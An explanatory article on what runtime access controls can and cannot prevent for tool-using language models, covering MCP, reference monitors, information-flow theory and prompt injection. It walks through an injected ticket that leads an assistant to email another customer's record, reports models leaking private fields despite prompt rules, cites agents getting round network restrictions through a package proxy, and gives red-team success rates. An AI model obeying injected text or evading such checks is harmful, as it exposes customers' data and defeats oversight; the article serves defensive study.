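# What runtime access controls can and cannot prevent for data exposed to tool-using language models

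## How a tool-using model comes to hold data, and where a check can stand

A large language model is a program that receives text and produces text. To make it useful at work, developers connect it to tools, which are ordinary software that can query a database, search the web, open a file or send an email. A model with tools, which engineers often call an agent, can handle a customer's complaint from first reading to final reply, and it reads private data along the way. Runtime access control is software outside the model that allows or refuses each request while the system runs. Its main terms date from the early 1970s, long before language models. How much it can protect depends on where it sits in the system and what information it receives.

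Suppose a firm with 10,000 customers has assigned 40 of them to Ana, a support worker. Her assistant, an application built around a language model, can query the customer database, read the tickets that customers write, send email, and save notes to a memory that persists between conversations. A configuration file on the same system holds an API key, a secret string that the firm's software presents to an outside service to identify itself. The key is 128 bits long, usually written as 32 hexadecimal characters. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys of that length, so nobody will guess it, but anyone who sees it can copy it.

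### One request through the loop

Ana types a question: has customer 2214 had the refund yet, and if so, could the assistant email them the date?

The application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source runtime for such assistants, in which the context contains the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, relevant items from memory and any constraints set by the application. So private data can be in the context before any tool has run. For example, a note that the assistant saved about customer 2214 last week may already be there.

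The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives such a request three main parts, an identifier, a tool name and an input. For Ana's question it might look like this:

```
{"id": "call_01", "name": "query_customers",
 "input": {"customer_id": 2214, "fields": ["refund_date", "email"]}}
```

At this moment nothing has happened to the database. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* has it; other software must pick the request up and carry it out, and that software can decline. Jin and colleagues write the decision as a function:

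$$d = D(t, a, s, p)$$

Here t is the tool the model has named, a the arguments it has filled in, s the current state of the system and p the policy in force. The outcome d is to allow the call, refuse it, or stop and ask a person. Their runtime applies its rules in order, starting with fixed safety prohibitions. Next, if the session is read-only, it refuses anything that would make a change. It then applies prohibitions specific to the present task, so that no broader permission can override them, followed by the host application's own rules and the defaults of the chosen mode. If no rule matches, the tool's own setting determines whether the runtime asks a person or goes ahead.

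When the runtime denies a call, it adds a message to the context reporting the denial. The loop then continues, and the model may propose something else.

If the check allows the call, the tool runs and the database returns the row. The application formats the result for the model, perhaps redacts parts of it, and adds it to the context. Then it calls the model again. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output. This time the model proposes an email, the check runs again, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call or the application reaches its limit on rounds.

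The model now holds the customer's row in its context, though the row has not changed the model itself. Unless the application removes the row, it is part of the input to every later step, including steps that have nothing to do with refunds.

Two common variations change where the firm can place its own check. In the first, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and may run several searches before returning a response. The customer's application usually has no part in that inner loop, so it cannot check the individual steps, but it can decide beforehand whether to enable the tool. In the second, the model writes a short program that makes the tool calls, so the check has to happen while the program is running. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an approval setting that pauses the program at a call until someone approves it.

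### What the Model Context Protocol does

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared set of rules for messages between AI applications and the services that hold data. Before MCP, every new data source needed a custom connector, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Now the firm can put one MCP server in front of the customer database and another in front of the ticket system, and any application that follows the protocol can list the tools on each server and call them. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits.

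The protocol's documents call Ana's assistant the host. Inside the host, a separate client handles the connection to each server. Since the version of 28 July 2026, every request is sent without a session and repeats the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. The kind of request and the name of the tool also appear in the message's headers, the labelled lines before its body. A gateway, a program that inspects traffic between client and server, can therefore route, authorise or count calls without opening the body. The headers would show that the assistant is calling `query_customers`, but not that it wants customer 2214, unless the tool's definition marks that argument for copying into a header, as the Model Context Protocol specification for tools permits.

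MCP carries requests and leaves security enforcement to whoever builds the host and the servers. Its general specification sets out principles of consent, privacy and tool safety, but states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Authorisation is also optional under the project's November 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

### Four places for a check

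Software can intervene at four points in the loop, and it has different information at each.

| Point | What software there can read | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval, in front of the database or search index | The query, the identity behind it, the rows about to leave | The purpose of the query and the later use of the rows |
| At the tool call, between model and tool | The tool's name, its arguments, the session, a count of earlier calls | The result, which does not exist yet |
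| At egress, where data leaves the system | The outgoing text and its destination | The origin of each phrase, unless another component has tracked it |
| At storage, when the assistant writes to memory, files or logs | The note, and who can read the place where it will lie | The later conversations that will load it |

Egress includes the email tool, the assistant's replies, links that load automatically, network lookups and the arguments of tool calls. A web search, for example, sends its search terms to an outside company. One call can therefore need checking both for the operation it requests and for the data it sends out.

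MCP's division of labour also affects what information a check can use. The Model Context Protocol architecture document specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another; the full history stays with the host. This helps privacy, but it also means that a check in the database's server evaluates Ana's query with no record that the assistant opened a strange ticket a moment earlier. A check in the host can have that history, but the history is a long stretch of ordinary language, which is much harder to write exact rules about than a customer number.

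### Principals, policies and the reference monitor

An access check must identify the principal, which is the person, program or service in whose name a request is made. The principal proves its identity or rights by presenting a credential, such as a password, an API key or an access token. In MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an authorisation server issues a token, the assistant presents it on the user's behalf, and the MCP server validates it and applies its own local policy. If the assistant's database tool presents Ana's credential, the database can treat the request as hers, but if the tool uses a general service account, the database cannot distinguish Ana from anyone else at the firm.

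Some credentials are themselves proof of permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls these capabilities and defines one as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. A customer number or the identifier of an open shopping basket proves no such permission, even when a server has just given it to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, servers that authenticate their callers should treat such an identifier as a name and check the caller's permission on every call. The 1975 paper's glossary also defines "authorize" as granting a principal access to certain information. That definition does not cover what the principal may do with the information afterwards.

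A policy is the set of rules governing which principals may perform which operations on which objects. In Ana's case, the policy might let a support worker read a customer's row if the row lists that worker as responsible. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, distinguishes the policy from the mechanism that enforces it. The distinction is useful because the two can fail independently, and a careless policy still lets the wrong data out even when the mechanism enforces it perfectly.

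The enforcing component is the reference monitor, a concept that goes back to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The monitor must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These three requirements remain in a current US government standard, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces.

Each requirement is easy to break in a system like Ana's. A monitor is not always invoked if the assistant can also open the database file directly from a command line. Indirect routes can bypass the monitor too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recounts an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions because a shared service for downloading software packages would make outside requests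 on their behalf. A monitor is not tamperproof if the assistant can write to the folder that holds the monitor's policy. The requirement that a monitor be small is a reason not to use a second language model for the job, since nobody can state exactly what such a model will permit, let alone test it completely. The paper calls such monitors "unpredictably probabilistic".

According to the same paper, the monitor can span several enforcement points, such as a tool gateway and a proxy for outgoing traffic, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action before it happens and cannot be bypassed. The paper also recommends that designers treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs. The protection should hold whether a forbidden request comes from an attacker, a mistake or an aim of the model's own, so designers need not assume that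 the model is hostile.

### Four kinds of control

Authentication establishes which principal is making a request. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, the client sends its access token with every HTTP request, even within the same session, and the server responds to an invalid or expired token with a 401 error.

Authorisation determines whether a principal may perform a given operation on a given object. A valid token can still be too narrow for a request, in which case the server should return a 403 error and name the wider permission needed. The client may then request that permission, which the user often has to approve, so the refusal is not necessarily final.

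Metering counts calls, rows, tokens, bytes or money, and blocks requests beyond a limit. It needs a running record, whereas a simple authorisation rule can be applied to each request on its own.

Content filtering examines the text itself. It may look for a fixed pattern, such as the format of a credential, or try to classify a passage by its meaning. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that sits between an assistant and its tool servers, combines content filtering with other kinds of check. Before a call reaches a tool server, the gateway applies lists of permitted and forbidden tools, an approval step and rate limits. When the response comes back, the gateway scans it for injected instructions, credentials, personal data and links that could carry data away, then blocks, cleans or logs what it finds. The protection depends heavily on configuration, because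 the list of permitted tools is empty by default and an empty list permits every tool.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an access control

To avoid some of this work, a developer might write "only look up customers assigned to Ana" in the assistant's standing instructions. The model may well comply nearly every time, but no software outside the model checks its queries against that instruction. Suppose the model once proposes a query for customer 7301, who is assigned to one of Ana's colleagues. If the database tool uses the general service account, the database receives a well-formed query with a valid credential and returns the row.

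The instruction does badly on all three requirements. Nothing invokes it, and other text in the same context can override it, including text from a customer's ticket that the model mistakes for an instruction (prompt injection). Verifying it would require verifying the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the meaning of such an instruction depends on circumstances. For example, the model has to decide whether "assigned" includes a customer whom Ana is covering for a sick colleague, and its behaviour can vary from one run to the next.

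A formal policy can be wrong about the sick colleague too, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a policy captures what people meant. But a flawed policy is wrong in the same way each time, and an administrator can read it, find the error and correct it. Protection cannot depend on instructions, though they are still useful because a model that follows them proposes fewer calls that the monitor must refuse.

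The developer can often move the constraint out of the text. OpenAI advises against making a model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In Ana's case, the query tool doesn't need a field for the user's identity. The application attaches it from her login, so the model has no field in which to enter a different name.

### What the firm wants from its controls

The firm has five aims for the software around Ana's assistant.

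1. It wants to stop prompt injection, so that no sentence in a customer's ticket can bring about a query or an email that Ana did not ask for.
2. Row-level permissions should hold. Whatever anyone types, the assistant should obtain the rows of Ana's 40 customers and none of the other 9,960.
3. There should be a limit on how much anyone can take through the assistant, even from rows that Ana may read.
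4. The API key should never turn up in a reply, an email or a saved note.
5. When a customer moves to one of Ana's colleagues, the firm wants to withdraw what the assistant has already read about that customer, including anything it has written into its own memory.

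## Permission to read and permission to pass on

Ana may read the row for customer 2214, and so may her assistant when it works for her. That permission does not by itself allow the assistant to share the row's contents with a courier company or a marketing tool. The check in front of the database decides whether each query may read the data. The question of whether the assistant may pass the data on comes up later, when it writes an email or fills in the arguments of another tool call.

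An access decision applies authorisation to a single request by determining whether a principal may perform a particular operation on an object at that moment. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a simple model in which the system keeps a set A of triples, and principal p has right r to object o exactly when ⟨p, o, r⟩ is in A. Information flow instead concerns whether what an observer sees depends on a particular datum. The observer might be a customer who opens an email or the company behind a search tool.

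An output can depend on data without copying it. If the assistant writes one email when a customer is in arrears and a different one when the customer is not, the email carries that information even though neither version contains the word "arrears". Access control does not cover this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes sandboxing (confining a program to certain resources), which controls whether an agent gets information, from information-flow control, which constrains what happens to that information afterwards.

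### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The customer can stop the service from reading any other data, but the service needs its input to do the work. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot pass the input to anyone except the customer. Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike bad work, which shows in the service's outputs.

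Lampson listed ways the service could leak the data. It can keep the data in its own memory until its owner calls, write it to a file the owner can open, send a message, or encode it in the bill. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can read a signal from the changes in speed. Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. For Ana's assistant, saved notes are storage, emails are a legitimate channel, and the pauses between tool calls could serve as a covert one.

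A program that keeps no memory between calls is confined if it calls no other program. Lampson judged this "total isolation" impractical, and an assistant under this rule could not look up a refund. A looser rule lets the program call others that are trusted or are themselves confined. For the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything that goes into the channel, much as a buyer can work out a bill in advance from published prices.

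Masking can be burdensome, and a less burdensome option is to accept some leakage but limit how much. Suppose the firm allows the assistant to send customers only a fixed sentence with one blank, for a refund date within the past year. Leaving aside what the email's timing and recipient could reveal, the blank can carry at most log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits, whereas a free-text email can carry a whole customer record.

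### Labels that combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, objected that most access controls govern immediate access to an object and ignore the paths along which information can travel afterwards. Denning's remedy was to give every object a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from both. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and puts it into object b, the flow is secure only when

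$$\underline{a}_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus \underline{a}_n \rightarrow \underline{b}$$

where an underlined letter stands for the object's class. Denning showed that under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above them both. In one of the paper's examples the classes are combinations of the labels medical, financial and criminal, and information may move only to an object that has at least the same labels. By the same rule, a note that draws on the rows of customers 2214 and 2290 carries both customers' labels, so the assistant may send it to neither of them.

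Denning also identified that information can flow through an instruction the computer never executes. Suppose b starts at a nonzero value and the program contains the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". When a is not 0, the assignment doesn't run and b keeps its value. Anyone who then finds b unchanged knows that a was not 0, so information has passed from a to b.

Language-model agents can leak in the same way. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) got agents to disclose private facts by omission. An outsider could tell which records were genuine by seeing which ones an agent declined to alter. The agent had written nothing sensitive, so an output scanner had nothing to find.

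### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the absence of flow an exact definition. One group of users, G, does not interfere with another, G′, if nothing that G does affects what G′ sees. In symbols, for every sequence of commands w and every user u in G′,

$$[[w]]_u = [[P_G(w)]]_u$$

The left side is the output u receives after the system carries out the command sequence w. On the right, P_G(w) is w with every command from G deleted. If the two outputs are always equal, u cannot tell whether G did anything.

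Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls the deletion a purge and treats each action by the observer as an experiment to find out what the others did. Rushby preferred this definition to earlier ones based on access control, which were tied to one mechanism and gave no guidance where that mechanism fell short. It was also easy to build an obviously insecure system that technically satisfied such a policy.

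Goguen and Meseguer's definition deletes commands. For a datum in a database it is more convenient to vary the datum and leave the commands alone. A related condition, observational determinism, does this. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write it as

$$\forall\, t, t' \in T:\quad t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

T is the set of the system's possible runs, t[0] is the state in which run t begins, and the subscript L marks what an observer with low clearance can see. If two runs start in states that this observer cannot tell apart, the observer must not be able to tell the runs apart either. The formula is difficult for a monitor because it quantifies over two runs, t and t′.

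### Why watching one run is not enough

Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program before a violation. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way.

1. The monitor observes the steps of the run in progress. It has no information about what the program would have done with other inputs.
2. Its verdict on a run therefore depends on that run alone. Any policy it enforces must have the form ∀σ ∈ Π: P̂(σ), which means that a system with the set of runs Π complies exactly when each run σ passes the test P̂ by itself.
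3. The monitor cannot consult the future either. A violation must show within a finite stretch of the run, and no later step may be able to put it right. Policies that satisfy these conditions are called safety properties.
4. Whether an output depends on a datum is a matter of what the output would have been if the datum had been different, and that is a fact about other runs.
5. So no monitor of this class enforces the absence of information flow exactly.

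A runtime monitor can enforce access control because a violation is a single run that ends with an unauthorised operation, and the monitor can detect that operation before it happens. Clarkson and Schneider note that a violation of observational determinism is instead a pair of runs. Every information-flow policy they examined also required comparing more than one run, but proving this for all such policies would require an agreed definition of information flow, and none exists.

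To see the limit, suppose the firm uses a courier to collect returned goods, and the courier has no right to know who owes the firm money. Databases X and Y are identical except for one row, which shows customer 2214 in arrears in X but not in Y. Now consider three possible assistants, each of which reads that row, as Ana's permissions allow, and then emails the courier a collection day.

| Assistant | Email when the database is X | Email when the database is Y |
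|---|---|---|
| Always Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Always Wednesday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Day chosen by arrears | Tuesday | Wednesday |

The assistants that always name the same day reveal nothing about the row, but the one that chooses the day by arrears reveals everything the courier was not supposed to learn, once the courier notices the pattern. Yet its run on X is identical, step for step, to a run of the always-Tuesday assistant, and its run on Y to a run of the always-Wednesday assistant. A monitor that allows every run of the two harmless assistants therefore also allows every run of the leaky one.

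Even a monitor that reads the entire database and the whole email cannot distinguish the harmless run from the leaky one, because the database and the email are the same in both. To tell the runs apart, it would have to examine the assistant's inner workings or test the assistant on other data, and either would take it outside the class that Schneider defined.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, later separated the actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. This distinction further limits what a monitor at the tool gateway can enforce. The gateway can stop the email to the courier, but it cannot stop the model from using the row to choose a day once the row is in the context.

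Refusals can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If some runs are removed so that the system always outputs the secret bit, an observer learns it every time. This problem does not arise with an access-control policy, because a system that complies with the policy still complies after runs are removed.

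### Stricter monitors and repeated runs

The result rules out only exact enforcement. Schneider notes in a footnote that a monitor can still prevent information flow by enforcing a stricter rule, though this also stops some harmless runs. His paper includes one such rule, "No Send after FileRead". Its monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", switches to "file read" at the first such operation, and then blocks every message. Applied to Ana's assistant, the rule would block all email after the first database query, so the assistant could not email the courier a collection day or tell customer 2214 about the refund.

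A less drastic rule was already in use when Denning wrote. Each process has a fixed clearance. It may read an object only if the object's class may flow to that clearance, and write to an object only if the clearance may flow to the object's class. Information can then move only in permitted directions, whatever the process does between reading and writing. This covers even information that a process reveals by not running an instruction. The rule can be applied without knowing how the process works, which makes it attractive for a language model.

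But the same feature makes it coarse, because the monitor must treat everything the assistant writes as if it contained everything the assistant was cleared to read. Label-tracking systems try to be more selective, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model mixes all its inputs, which makes it hard to establish which of them a given sentence came from.

The other reply, proposed in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010), is to run the program once for each security level. Each run receives a dummy value in place of any input above its level, and the system releases each output only from the run at that output's level. The leaky assistant would have one run that could read the arrears field and another that could not. The courier would receive only the email from the second run, so that email could not depend on the arrears.

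Devriese and Piessens proved for a small programming language that the method stops every forbidden flow, and that programs already free of such flows behave as before whenever they terminate. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) reports that all known techniques for securing programs without false alarms rely on this idea.

The drawback is the extra runs, whose number can grow exponentially as labels combine, according to *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021). If each of Ana's 40 customers had a separate label, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, although the system needs runs only for the combinations that its inputs and outputs use. The proof also assumes a deterministic program. A language model that samples its words can write two different emails from identical inputs, so "behaves as before" has no simple meaning for it. Sampling affects the protection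 against leaks less, because a model cannot pass on a field that it never received. The firm could have a separate assistant write to the courier, and give that assistant only the address and the available days.

Someone could also try to prove, before the program runs, that its output never depends on the secret. Clarkson and Schneider show that for policies like observational determinism, this reduces to an ordinary safety proof about two copies of the system running side by side. Such a proof has to cover every possible pair of inputs, which is feasible for a short program but a far larger task for a language model that takes free text as input.

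### Which flows are appropriate

Even if the firm could enforce noninterference exactly, it would not want to everywhere. Purdue University's lecture notes, *Noninterference and nondeducability*, give the example of a password. A login screen has to respond differently to right and wrong guesses, so its output must depend on the secret. The refund email is likewise meant to depend on the customer's row. Systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate and authorised lowering of a label so that some of the data can be passed on more widely. In Rushby's diagrams, information may pass from top secret to confidential only through a trusted component called the downgrader. The formalism does not determine what the downgrader should let through.

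Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, judges whether a flow of information is appropriate to its setting. It describes the flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which the sender shares it. In the refund email, the sender is the firm, the recipient and the subject are both customer 2214, the information is a date, and the condition is that the customer has asked. The firm should not send the same date from the same row to the customer's landlord. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but may be inappropriate in a request for product support.

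Schneider's triple of principal, object and right has fewer elements than this list. It includes the reader, but not later recipients or the purpose of the read. The assistant makes the same permitted read, ⟨assistant, row 2214, read⟩, whether it is answering a question about a refund or compiling a marketing list.

Purpose is missing because a monitor can observe the steps in a run, such as a query, but not what somebody intends to do with the result. The database could require a stated purpose with every query. As with Ana's identity, the application would have to supply it, not the model. Even then, recording a purpose would not guarantee that the data is used only for that purpose.

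### An experiment on passing data on

Dong and colleagues tested what happens when a model legitimately has data but its instructions forbid a particular use of it. Each session contained an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The model had to prepare the arguments of a tool call for a neutral product offer, using a form with room for all four facts. In most sessions, the context also included an untrusted document that claimed, with varying insistence, that the facts were required. The researchers combined six levels of this pressure with four levels of privacy instruction and ran each combination once on each of five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic's Claude family, for a total of 120 sessions. They counted a session as a leak if at least one of the four facts appeared word for word in the arguments.

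Half the sessions, 60 of 120, had a leak.

| Privacy instruction in the prompt | Sessions with a leak | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 66.7% | 48.8–80.8% |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 of 30 | 60.0% | 42.3–75.4% |
| Do not send these four fields | 14 of 30 | 46.7% | 30.2–63.9% |
| The same, tied to purpose and destination, and placed above any conflicting document | 8 of 30 | 26.7% | 14.2–44.4% |

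The top row is a baseline. Nobody had told those models to withhold anything, so any leaks there were not disobedience. The models in the other 90 sessions had a stated rule and broke it in 40 of them. When a leak occurred, it revealed an average of 3.25 of the four facts.

The strictest wording worked much better on some models than on others. Neither DeepSeek model leaked under it in six sessions each, while the Claude models leaked in 8 of 18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions both with no rule and under the strictest one. A firm that tested its wording on one model and then changed to another could lose the protection without noticing. Reading the model's prose would not reliably have exposed the problem either. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the researchers' word-based markers detected no text in any of them that made an exception to the rule.

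These figures are rough, because each model had only six sessions at each level of instruction and a single outcome moves a rate by almost 17 percentage points. There was only one task, all the people were fictitious, and the researchers captured the arguments locally, so no data went to anyone. Eleven responses contained no arguments that the software could recover, and they counted as sessions without a leak. Ten of them came from Claude Haiku 4.5, so its rate of 20.8%, the lowest of the five, may be too low. The gentlest level of pressure consisted of the empty form fields with no document, and the paper doesn't report results by level, so it is unclear how much of the leakage was due to the document and how much to the form fields. The experiment does establish that a clear prohibition in the prompt, even one that names the fields, can fail in an ordinary-looking call.

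Dong and colleagues propose to check the call itself. Their rule is a function of five things:

$$\text{allow}(\text{source},\ \text{datum},\ \text{purpose},\ \text{recipient},\ \text{field})$$

A call violates the rule when the model puts a piece of data from its context into a field where the rule does not allow it. For Ana's assistant, the rule could allow customer 2214's email address, taken from the customer database, in the "to" field of a refund reply but not in the "notes" field of a call to a marketing service. An ordinary tool permission cannot make this distinction because it controls only whether the assistant may call the marketing service.

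The monitor does not rely on the model for any of the five values. A tool's destination and permitted fields are fixed when it is registered, the active task supplies the purpose, and each protected item carries a record of its source. In a small test on 12 of the existing sessions, the monitor blocked all 12 forbidden calls. In a second version of the test, it blocked all nine forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones. Both tests were replays against a dummy recipient, with complete records of where everything came from, so they confirm that the mechanism works as designed but do not estimate how well it would perform in real use.

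The monitor recognises exact copies, planted marker values, and conversions registered beforehand, such as from an income to a customer tier. A copied value is visible within a single run, so Schneider's limit does not prevent a monitor from stopping it. The paper also defines violations in which the output varies with the protected datum without repeating it, and the researchers had to compare runs to detect them.

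The two DeepSeek models received matched profiles that differed only in income, along with a rule against using it. Almost all the outputs differed between incomes, but every pair of outputs for the same income also differed, because the models vary their wording from call to call. The customer tier, the field most likely to reveal the income, was "standard" in all 60 calls. When the rule allowed the models to set the tier by income, they did so in all 30 calls, which shows that the test could have detected an influence on that field.

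That comparison took 60 calls, in a test where the researchers controlled the data and knew which field to watch. A monitor in front of a live tool must decide from a single call. If the assistant tells the courier "Tuesday" because customer 2214 is in arrears, the monitor will let the email through, since the text contains neither a protected value nor a registered conversion of one.

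## Whether access checks stop prompt injection

The firm's first aim was to stop prompt injection, in which the model treats text as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads during a task. This is the usual danger for an assistant that mostly reads tickets.

A prompt injection can harm the firm only if the injected text reaches the model, the model treats it as an instruction, and other software carries out a harmful action. A runtime access check applies only to the last of these steps. By the time it refuses a tool call, the text is already in the model's context.

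Published figures for "attack success" measure different events. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, counted a success whenever the model proposed the attacker's call with the right arguments. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts only calls that get past the runtime controls and have an outside effect the user did not authorise. A strict check can reduce the second count to zero even if the model follows every injected instruction.

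Prompt injection can cause harm without a tool call. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that controls on actions do not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. For example, a ticket could lead the assistant to tell Ana, falsely, that her manager has already approved a refund. The assistant would only be answering its user, and Ana would issue the refund herself.

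### A request hidden in a ticket

Suppose a complaint arrives from the account of customer 2290, one of Ana's 40 customers. Below the complaint, the writer has added that support must reply with the full record of customer 2214, another of Ana's customers. Ana has not read that far when she asks the assistant to deal with the ticket, and the model treats the added sentence as an instruction.

| Call | What an ordinary check receives | Decision under the firm's policy |
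|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Ana's credential, the ticket number | Allow, because Ana handles this customer |
| Query customer 2214, all fields | Ana's credential, the customer number | Allow, because Ana handles this customer too |
| Email customer 2290 | Ana's credential, a registered address, some text | Allow, because support workers write to customers |

Every access decision follows the policy, yet one customer receives another customer's record. Restricting the assistant to writing only to registered customers would not have prevented this, because the person who wrote the injected prompt used a registered account.

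The check still limited the injection to records that Ana may read. If the writer had asked for customer 7301, who is assigned to one of Ana's colleagues, a database that received Ana's credential would have refused the query.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem, involving a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use and the operators kept billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

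The compiler had authority from both its operators and its user, and its request to open a file didn't show which authority it was using. It was a confused deputy, a program led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token described in the 1975 paper on protection. The user passes the compiler a capability for a file instead of the file's name, and the compiler uses that capability to write to the file. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore can't direct the compiler to write there. Similarly, when Ana opens the ticket, the firm's application could give the assistant one capability to read customer 2290's row and another to reply to that customer. The query for customer 2214 would then fail, whatever instructions the model had adopted. However, somebody must know beforehand which objects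 the task will need.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and an insecure website passes them to its database. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which set the command's structure before the user's input is added, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. The same fix won't work for a language model, because it receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

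David C concludes that developers should expect to reduce the risk, not eliminate it, and should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. Under this rule, Ana's assistant could still read customer 2290's row after opening the ticket, but not customer 2214's, so the attack in the example would fail. The rule is also very restrictive, because if the assistant next opened a ticket from customer 2214 in the same conversation, a strict reading would leave it almost no privileges, only those that both customers have.

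### The argument for a limit

The example generalises to an argument about access checks as such.

1. To do its job, the model reads text that its user does not control.
2. That text can change the model's next action.
3. An ordinary access check receives the request and the identity of the caller, but not the reason for the request.
4. Some harmful requests look, to the check, like requests that the task needs.
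5. Therefore a policy that permits the task also permits some injected actions.

The last step is short enough to write out. Let v(c) stand for everything the check receives about a call c, including the session's state, and let D be its decision under a fixed policy. Suppose c is a call that the task needs and c′ is a harmful call that an injection has brought about. Then

$$v(c) = v(c') \;\Rightarrow\; D(v(c)) = D(v(c'))$$

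The check must allow both or refuse both. If it refuses both, the task fails, and if it allows both, the injection succeeds.

The conclusion applies to only some injected actions, and it does not establish how many there are or how much damage they do. In the ticket example, the query for customer 2214 is identical to one Ana might want on any working day, but a query for customer 7301 never is. Based on this argument, a defender can train the model to rarely propose c′, give the check more information so that v(c) and v(c′) differ, or write narrower policies so that fewer harmful calls resemble permitted ones.

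### Text the user does not control

The model reads such text because a job like Ana's consists of working through tickets. The text can also be planted in many other places. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) add tools' descriptions of themselves and memory that an assistant saved in an earlier session.

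A filter can remove some injected text before the model reads it. David C warns against filters that match known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a request. Classifiers based on meaning are harder to evade, but those trained for one setting may do poorly in another. In a stress test by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time against classifiers built for chat safety. Adding warnings to the prompt worked better, cutting the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though it made some models worse at their ordinary tasks.

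### How often models follow injected text

Whether the text can change the model's next action has to be tested, and the result depends heavily on the attacker. A fixed test replays attacks prepared beforehand. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns whether each attempt worked and revises the next one. Kurakin and colleagues describe twelve published defences that another research team tested in 2025. Nearly all attacks had failed against these defences in fixed tests, but success rates rose above 90% when the team let the attacks adapt to each defence.

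Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, gives results from both kinds of test. The fixed test comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking models. It consists of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and the attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Against the best model from another company, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time.

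Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan had trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier models and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Opus 5. Only 0.56% of the attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

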